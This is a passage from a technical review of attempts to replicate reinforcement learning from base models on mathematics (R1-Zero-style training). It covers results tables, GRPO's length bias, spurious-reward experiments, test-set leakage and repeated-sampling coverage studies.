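Hu and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with the same recipe. After training, the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 1.0%, 3.5%, 17.9% and 48.1% on the AIME. Zeng and colleagues measured all four base models at under 5%, so the larger models gained far more percentage points. This supports the claim that the same reinforcement learning improves a better base model more, although the starting scores come from a different group, which used its own prompts.

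Two groups looked at self-checking in Qwen2.5-32B, and they disagree about whether the model did it before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues report that their model almost never checked its earlier steps at the start of training and learned to do so later, but they support this with only a few sample responses. Zeng and colleagues labelled responses systematically and found plenty of checking in the base model. Their evidence is better, though different prompts could explain some of the disagreement.

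### A base model with public training data

Nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's pretraining data for test questions, so it is hard for other groups to rule out that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score by bringing out memorised answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) could rule this out more convincingly because the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its Olmo models, including the pretraining text.

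*Olmo 3* reports zero RL on its 7-billion-parameter base model, using 13,300 mathematics problems checked for overlap with the pretraining data and the tests. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly. The starting and final scores were close to those in *DAPO*, although the model was much smaller and trained for about a tenth as many steps.

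As a control, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards. If the model had memorised the tests, random rewards might still have raised its scores, as other researchers had seen with other models. Its scores instead stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that the original gains came from rewarding correct answers. Few other replications have comparable evidence.

Olmo 3 is a less clean test of learning without examples. Late in pretraining, the developers added instruction data and chains of thought to prepare the model for later stages. They also compared two early versions of the base model. During reinforcement learning, the version with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers or to backtrack. "Zero" RL skips the supervised stage after pretraining, but a developer can include much the same material in pretraining. For most other base models,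 outsiders can't tell how much of this material was included.

### A trillion parameters

The largest published replication came in July 2026, when Tang, Cao and colleagues applied zero RL to a base model from the Chinese company Ant Group (*Ring-Zero*, 2026). The model has 1 trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They followed DeepSeek in rewarding correct answers and correct format, sampling 16 responses per question, and updating the reference model every 400 steps.

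After 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, 11 points above R1-Zero. It scored 84.2% on the 2026 contest, whose questions had much less time to leak into training data. Tang and colleagues do not report the base model's scores, so the gain from training is unknown. They also raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in stages and switched to harder problems partway through, which makes the training curve as hard to extrapolate as R1-Zero's.

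A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained with the same recipe, scored about 71% after 5,200 steps. It reached 86.2% when it was instead trained to imitate the larger model's solutions. Imitation thus beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin, which agrees with DeepSeek's finding but not Mistral's.

Training at this size was unstable. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and rounding differences lead the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In trials on the smaller model, these differences built up until training collapsed within about 800 steps. Tang and colleagues corrected the probability ratio to account for the mismatch. They also found that training collapsed without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, although three of the earlier projects had removed that penalty without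 trouble.

Tang and colleagues confirm that length is a poor measure of reasoning. Their smaller model wrote increasingly long answers even to easy questions it already got right. Raising its length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. They attribute the growth in length to a version of the algorithm that gives longer responses more weight.

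They report that the trillion-parameter model began to number its steps and check its work without special encouragement, while the smaller one needed an extra reward for this. Their evidence is mostly selected examples. Later stages fine-tuned the base model on its own shortest correct solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning, raising the AIME score to 93.5%. These stages are no longer zero RL, even though the model generated the examples itself.

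### How far the replications reach

The table gives single-answer accuracy on the 2024 AIME. A dash means that the developers did not report a figure.

| Group | Starting model | Size | Algorithm | Training steps | Before | After | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero RL* | | | | | | | |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral Small | 24B | GRPO | 100 or more | 0.5% | 13.1% | Code, models |
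| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 32B | GRPO | – | 4.5% | 27.2% | Code, models |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 32B | PPO | 1,200 | – | 48.1% | Code, data, weights |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 32B | Modified GRPO | About 5,000 | Near 0% | 50% | Code, data |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 | 7B | Modified GRPO | About a tenth of the row above | Near 0% | Close to 50% | Everything, including pretraining data |
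| Tang and colleagues | Ling 2.5 flash | 104B | Modified GRPO | 5,200 | – | 71% | Method |
| Tang and colleagues | Ling 2.5 | 1T | Modified GRPO | 3,600 | – | 89.1% | Method |
| *After a supervised start* | | | | | | | |
| Kimi Team | Moonshot's own | – | Mirror descent | – | – | 77.5% | Method |
| *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3 | – | Modified GRPO | – | 26.8% | 73.6% | Method; weights of the 24B model |

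The basic finding has held up well. Groups in several countries have raised accuracy on checkable problems by rewarding correct answers. They used different algorithms and started with base models from at least five developers, so neither an undisclosed trick at DeepSeek nor contamination of one company's data could explain all of these results.

There is much less evidence near R1-Zero's own size. Of the zero RL runs in the table, only the two by Tang and colleagues used models with more than 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3-Base, but most groups can't afford to train it, and no run in the table started from it. The table also can't show how accuracy depends on training compute, because a step can mean anything from 512 to 8,192 responses, which makes the step counts incomparable.

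Much of the rest of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Six of the ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are from this family, and both attempts to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run used Qwen2.5. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that Qwen models may not be representative, because they had already learned to follow instructions and check their work from the large amount of synthetic data Alibaba used in pretraining.

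## Experiments that vary the base model and the reward

If reinforcement learning creates the reasoning ability of a model like R1-Zero, the gains should disappear when the reward no longer depends on correct answers. A base model should also be able to learn to check its own work even if it didn't do so before this training. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, even a poor reward might work, and the choice of base model should matter a lot.

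Several groups have tested these predictions by changing the base model or the reward while keeping most of the training recipe fixed. Evidence about the base model is harder to interpret than evidence about the reward, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes. On any view, the base model must already produce some useful output, and the dispute is about how much.

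### Self-reflection before training

For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, including V3-Base, and looked for self-reflection in the responses. Searching for words like "wait" gave too many false positives, so they searched for more specific phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", and also used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses. Nearly all the base models showed self-reflection in at least some responses, as when V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

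V3-Base already reflected on its answers sometimes, so reinforcement learning did not create self-reflection in R1-Zero, but it did make it more common. The study counted a question if any one of eight responses contained reflection, so it is better evidence that base models can reflect than that they do so regularly.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's answers are more accurate when it reflects. They took questions on which it sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly.

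Their other finding is more awkward for anyone measuring gains. A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt, as these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show:

| Model and prompt | Average of five mathematics tests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, DeepSeek's template | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Base model, four worked examples | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Base model, Alibaba's template | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Base model, question alone | 38.2% | 69.0% |
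| After reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 80.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 13 to 51 points on average, depending on how the base model was prompted. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, and that a template therefore hurts its performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed published claims about reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat its own base model prompted with a few worked examples. This model easily does, but its base model is harder to beat when prompted with the question alone.

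In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version only on grade-school math problems, and its accuracy on much harder tests nearly doubled. Grade-school problems can't teach competition mathematics, so the training must have helped the model use what it already knew.

### The length bias in GRPO

The original version of GRPO divides by the length of each response. Liu and colleagues showed that this can make responses longer even if the reasoning gets no deeper. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the algorithm tries to increase

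(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token t. Every ratio is 1 before the first update, so the gradient of each token's log-probability has a weight proportional to Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 5,000. Each token's share of the advantage is −0.00116 in the short response and −0.000116 in the long one, so the longer response is penalised less per token. When both responses are correct, the shorter one is reinforced more per token. Over time, this favours brief correct answers and long wrong ones.

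The division by length has no basis in the goal of training, which is to maximise the expected reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The direction that increases expected reward most steeply is therefore an average, over sampled responses, of

(rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token t)

where π is the model's probability for the token given everything before it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Subtracting the mean only reduces noise and, apart from a constant factor, doesn't change the average direction. Neither the response's length nor the standard deviation of the rewards appears.

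Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It tries to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜÃᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Ãᵢ ), with Ãᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards

The software divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, which only rescales the updates. Removing the division by the standard deviation eliminates the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. With 16 responses, that division multiplies the advantages by 4.1 when one response is correct, but only by 2 when eight are.

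"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under both algorithms, rewards and response lengths rose together at first. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after reward growth slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the lengthening and produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. Five open-source implementations of PPO, including Hu and colleagues' replication of R1-Zero, also divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

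The bias is unlikely to be the main reason that R1-Zero's responses grew, though. On the MATH questions, correct responses averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong ones went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, and the bias should have limited the growth of the correct ones. These averages leave out responses that reached the length limit, many of which were probably wrong, but that doesn't affect the growth in correct responses.

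### Priming a weaker model

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model needs to show useful reasoning behaviors before reinforcement learning starts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero. For example, a model given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

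Before training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check results, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. To find out whether this explained the difference, they gave Llama various kinds of extra training first and then repeated the reinforcement learning:

| Extra training for Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought, or filler of matching length | About 30–35% |
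| 1,000 solutions that included backtracking | About as good as Qwen, or better |
| Solutions in the same style, all with wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical web text rich in the four behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of them | Little improvement |

The 1,000 solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. Llama apparently picked up a way of working from them, and reinforcement learning then taught it to use this successfully. The result with wrong answers makes it unlikely that Llama simply learned the right answers. When the examples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, and the other two faded.

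This is good evidence that the initial behaviours caused the difference between the two models, but much weaker evidence for the claim, which Gandhi and colleagues sometimes make, that a model must start with them. Countdown suits trial and error unusually well, the models were small, and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a 24-billion-parameter model that initially almost never checked its work learned to do so in about half of its responses without priming.

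### Rewards that ignore the correct answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested the prediction about rewards and got a startling result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using several rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
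| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Chance (a 50% probability for any response) | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

For the second reward, they kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Such answers may be close to the right one, so this reward, unlike a random one, could still encourage reasoning that is mostly sound.

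The same random and wrong-answer rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math, and found that it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it generated the output itself, often accurately. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they did not.

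Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 95%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Most of the other models did worse with this opening.

Code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training may also have reduced other bad behaviors, such as repetition.

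Random rewards push a model in a particular direction, which is surprising because GRPO should raise the probability of each response as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping blocks further increases above 0.6 and further decreases below 0.4, so a token that chance pushes past either limit tends to move back. A token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so only the lower limit has any effect, and on balance random rewards make likely tokens more likely.

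Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Peter Chen and colleagues argue that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement, and they report gains outside the Qwen family too. They think random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

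Training with random rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 71% on MATH-500. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the model scored 69% before reinforcement learning when given the questions without a template. The two groups' set-ups differed somewhat, but the simplest explanation is that random rewards mostly restored accuracy lost to an unsuitable prompt.

### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had also seen the tests. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Here is how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly:

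| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only part of each question. This is hard to explain except by memorization, especially since its ability to complete partial problems disappeared on tests released after the model.

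To test training without leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with five or ten steps each. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains at best, and these mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

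The comparison is slightly unfair because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. This was needed because the answers had so many decimal places that responses almost never earned an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Multi-step arithmetic is also a narrow kind of reasoning. But the experiment is strong evidence against concluding from *Spurious Rewards* that the correctness of the reward doesn't matter.

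Contests held after a model's training support the same conclusion on more realistic problems. On the 2025 AIME, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The contest has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems. DeepSeek's result with Qwen2-Math-7B also held up on that contest.

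Wu and colleagues went further and concluded that the gains from random rewards come mainly from leakage rather than mathematical ability. Later work makes this conclusion look too strong. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems, in the style of GSM8K, and some of their runs with random rewards still improved greatly. One version of OLMo 2 started at 13.5%, and four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

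Random rewards sometimes improve accuracy, even on problems the model can't have memorised, but they don't do so reliably. Mao and colleagues tested twelve versions of the model from the same late stage of its training. Random rewards raised average accuracy by more than 10 points in only three of them and lowered it by almost 12 in the worst case.

One of their controls shows that such a gain may involve learning little mathematics. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the successful run must have made it better at using arithmetic it already knew.

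### Controlling what the base model has learned

Qwen and Llama differ in far too many ways for a comparison between them to show which part of pretraining matters. A cleaner approach is to take one model and change only its earlier training. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B, giving some copies extra pretraining on mathematics before the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over five tests:

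| Extra pretraining | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% | 3.5 points |
| Mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% | 8.8 points |
| The same, plus questions joined to their answers | 0.1% | 20.7% | 20.6 points |

The copy with the lowest starting score gained the most, so a base model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much it will improve. Part of that gain may come from learning to handle the prompt template, since the extra pretraining used text without one. But the template can't explain why this copy also finished well above the others.

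Mao and colleagues found something similar using copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining. They trained each copy with correct or random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. By the end, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% on the arithmetic problems, but correct rewards now added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3.

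Random rewards began to produce large gains only once the model had reached mid-training, a late stage in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The gains seem to depend on the model's internal state as well as the quality of its answers. When two copies of the model learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, the copy from mid-training gained more on average, regardless of which copy had written the responses.

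Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled the starting point even more directly. They trained some copies of a model to produce a film quotation and others to avoid it, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact quotation. The copies trained to produce it learned quickly, while copies that never produced it learned nothing. An unmodified model that produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then succeeded, but a smaller one that produced it about 0.5% of the time failed.

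They also found that a model can learn to do something it almost never does at first if the reward gives credit for getting closer. For the quotation, they scored each response by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the target. This result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model anything outside its starting repertoire. The method is less useful for hard mathematics, where a developer who has only the final answer can't tell how close a failed attempt came. R1-Zero's reward gave no credit for getting closer.

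Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, using only word problems generated by a program, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The program also checked every step of a model's solution, and an answer counted as correct only if all the steps were right.

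One experiment started with a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the model on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved before. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less. The model had little left to learn from the easy problems, and the result for the hard ones is as expected from the zero-reward problem.

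Another experiment tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before reinforcement learning can build on it. In pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings. The model learned to solve longer problems in the second setting, even ones with 20 operations, when that setting had made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

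So the model needed to start with only a small amount of very simple knowledge, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine this with what it knew from elsewhere. The 1% figure probably won't apply to large models, since V3-Base uses about 370 times as many parameters for each token and learned from much messier text.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best single-answer accuracy on problems of that length. On the hardest problems, spending 80% worked best, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

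Finally, they added a reward for correct steps, which raised single-answer accuracy on the harder problems by 4–5%. DeepSeek had given up on process rewards partly because it couldn't judge steps reliably. Here the program had the correct steps, so the result suggests that the obstacle was unreliable judgements rather than rewarding steps in itself.

### Dividing the credit

With Alibaba's template, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five tests from 26.5% to 51.4%, a gain of 24.9 points. Dropping the template from the untrained model raises its average by 11.7 points, so roughly 47% of the gain needed no training. That share is 74% on a set of olympiad problems but only 30% on the AMC, an American high-school contest, and lower still on the 2024 AIME.

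About half of the gain is best credited to pretraining, which gave the model abilities that the prompt kept it from using. Reinforcement learning accounts for at most the other half, because an even better prompt might recover more. Part of pretraining's contribution on MATH-500 came from memorised problems, but the leakage tests don't measure how many points memorisation added.

These figures are a poor guide to R1-Zero. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics, whereas V3-Base was the least likely of the models Liu and colleagues tested to answer a bare question rather than continue the text. On the AIME, R1-Zero scored 39 points higher than the conventionally trained V3, which is about 60% of its lead over V3-Base. Reinforcement learning would therefore account for about 60% of the gain even if V3-Base already had all of V3's ability. This estimate is crude, but prompting and random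 rewards have not produced anything close to a 39-point gain on a contest that the model had not seen.

Any split of the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning applies to one combination of model and reward, because the two contributions depend on each other. The same reinforcement learning added 3.5 points to one copy of Llama and 20.6 to another. At the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Pretraining largely determined how much a model could gain, and in most of the clean tests the model needed correct rewards to achieve that gain reliably.

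## Repeated-sampling tests of whether training adds new abilities

If pretraining supplies the ability and reinforcement learning only brings it out, the base model should solve whatever the trained model can, given enough tries. Researchers test this by sampling hundreds of answers to each problem from both models and comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. When k is large, they often call this share coverage.

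A test with just two problems shows how coverage and ordinary accuracy can move in opposite directions. The first two columns give each model's chance of solving the problem on a single try:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

The base model's chance of solving problem B at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.994. Training almost triples the single-try score, but the trained model can no longer solve problem B, so the base model scores higher when both models get seven or more tries.

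Coverage is a net figure, so a model can learn to solve new problems in training and still end up with lower coverage than its base model. This would happen if it gained eight problems and lost ten. Separating gains from losses requires a list of which problems each model solved.

### Crossings across models and tasks

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained, including models from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *DAPO*. They gave the base and trained models the same prompt, with no worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem.

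The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues found similar reversals in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although most of the starting models in those tests had already undergone some instruction tuning or distillation.

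The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way. Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad-level problems, and the scores are for 821 problems kept out of training:

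| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Over the first 150 training steps, single-try accuracy more than doubled and coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, single-try accuracy on Omni-MATH rose only 3 points, while coverage fell more than 4 points. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones on all benchmarks at large k. This overstates their own results a little, because when they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH-500.

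Part of the lost coverage comes from reduced variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. However, a model can lose much of its variety and only a little coverage. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 148.5 distinct solutions per grade-school problem in 256 tries, while its trained version averaged 22.0. The trained version still solved 97.5% of the problems, compared with 100% for the base model.

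The best argument that the test measures something real is that it can detect abilities gained without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues included a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate R1's solutions, and it scored well above the base model at every k. They concluded that imitation can add new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning as currently practised stays within the limits of the base model. They left open whether much more training would change this, and they did not test R1-Zero.

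Other groups don't always find that the curves cross. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves crossed on the AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter model. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic task that is probably rare in pretraining data, training increased coverage at both sizes. The sampling settings also affected coverage at large k, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

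### Lucky answers

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. Language models don't guess this way, but base models do produce many different wrong answers, so some of their coverage may be luck.

Guessing inflates coverage more when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% coverage with 8,192 tries per problem. A random guesser who knew the 30 answers would be almost certain to find the right one within 256 tries.

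Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On the AIME, the figure was 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but luck also can't explain the crossings in programming, where a program has to pass every test.

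One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct shows how hard it is to separate sound reasoning from a lucky answer. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds up the number of owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, but it would have got the problem wrong if it had made only one of the mistakes.

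Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts a sample as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, but c is the number of samples that meet both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model from *DAPO*, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain of thought several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

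The base model caught up with the trained one by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead by the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 tries. The gap was especially clear in 2025, when the questions were too new for the base model to have seen. The models differed little on MATH-500 and another contest set, because the base model could solve most of those problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. Training did not improve results on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to its physics problems and free-form answers.

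They also calculate how strongly a reward for correct answers favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. With a large group of responses, GRPO's average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average reward is 0.27. The average is 0.63 higher for responses with sound reasoning and 0.07 lower for those with flawed reasoning. The formula does not cover reasoning that the model never produces.

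CoT-Pass@K is a sensible measure, but its reliability depends on how well the judge grades the reasoning. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge might fail a terse base-model solution that a mathematician would accept. They also tested only one pair of models. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) re-tested the measure in a study that mainly used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. With matched prompts, coverage at 256 tries stayed flat, and part of the apparent gain came from the prompt template.

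Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence that training can bring out existing habits. They used the small model's own unlabelled responses to find the direction in which changing its parameters would most affect its output. A single shift in that direction made the model write much longer solutions and raised its accuracy on held-out problems by 13.8 points, compared with 26.4 points from forty steps of reinforcement learning. They found the direction without using rewards, but they took the size of the shift from a trained copy of the model, so the result wasn't entirely independent of training. The rest of the gain needed more diffuse changes, which also made the model better at recovering from errors.

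### Training on problems the base model fails

Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues suspected that experiments like those of Yue and colleagues stop too early and cover too few subjects. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained for much longer on more varied problems and reported that coverage grew, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Liu and colleagues also reported some loss of coverage, so longer training does not fully solve the problem.

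The choice of problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some it had never solved in 256 tries. The model also became unable to solve others, and over time these losses offset more and more of the gains.

In a second experiment, researchers sorted the training problems by how many of eight responses were correct and let the model learn from only one category. Learning only from problems with no correct responses raised coverage above the base model's, while learning from easier problems could lower it. GRPO provides no learning signal when every sampled response to a problem is wrong, so the model presumably solved some of the hard problems on later tries. If so, much of the lost coverage comes from further training on problems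 the model can already solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, helped models with the hardest problems. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

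Curriculum training raised average coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, by 9.8 points on three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had failed 538 problems, counted across all five models. Curriculum training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved afterward, so the models could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

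This shows that a small amount of outside help, followed by reinforcement learning, can widen coverage. It's weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because imitating a teacher can widen coverage by itself.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, but here it solved only 15% of MATH-500 and none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try. Something in the set-up, such as a short length limit, may have lowered the scores. If so, the models might already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems under better conditions.

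### Building long solutions from short steps

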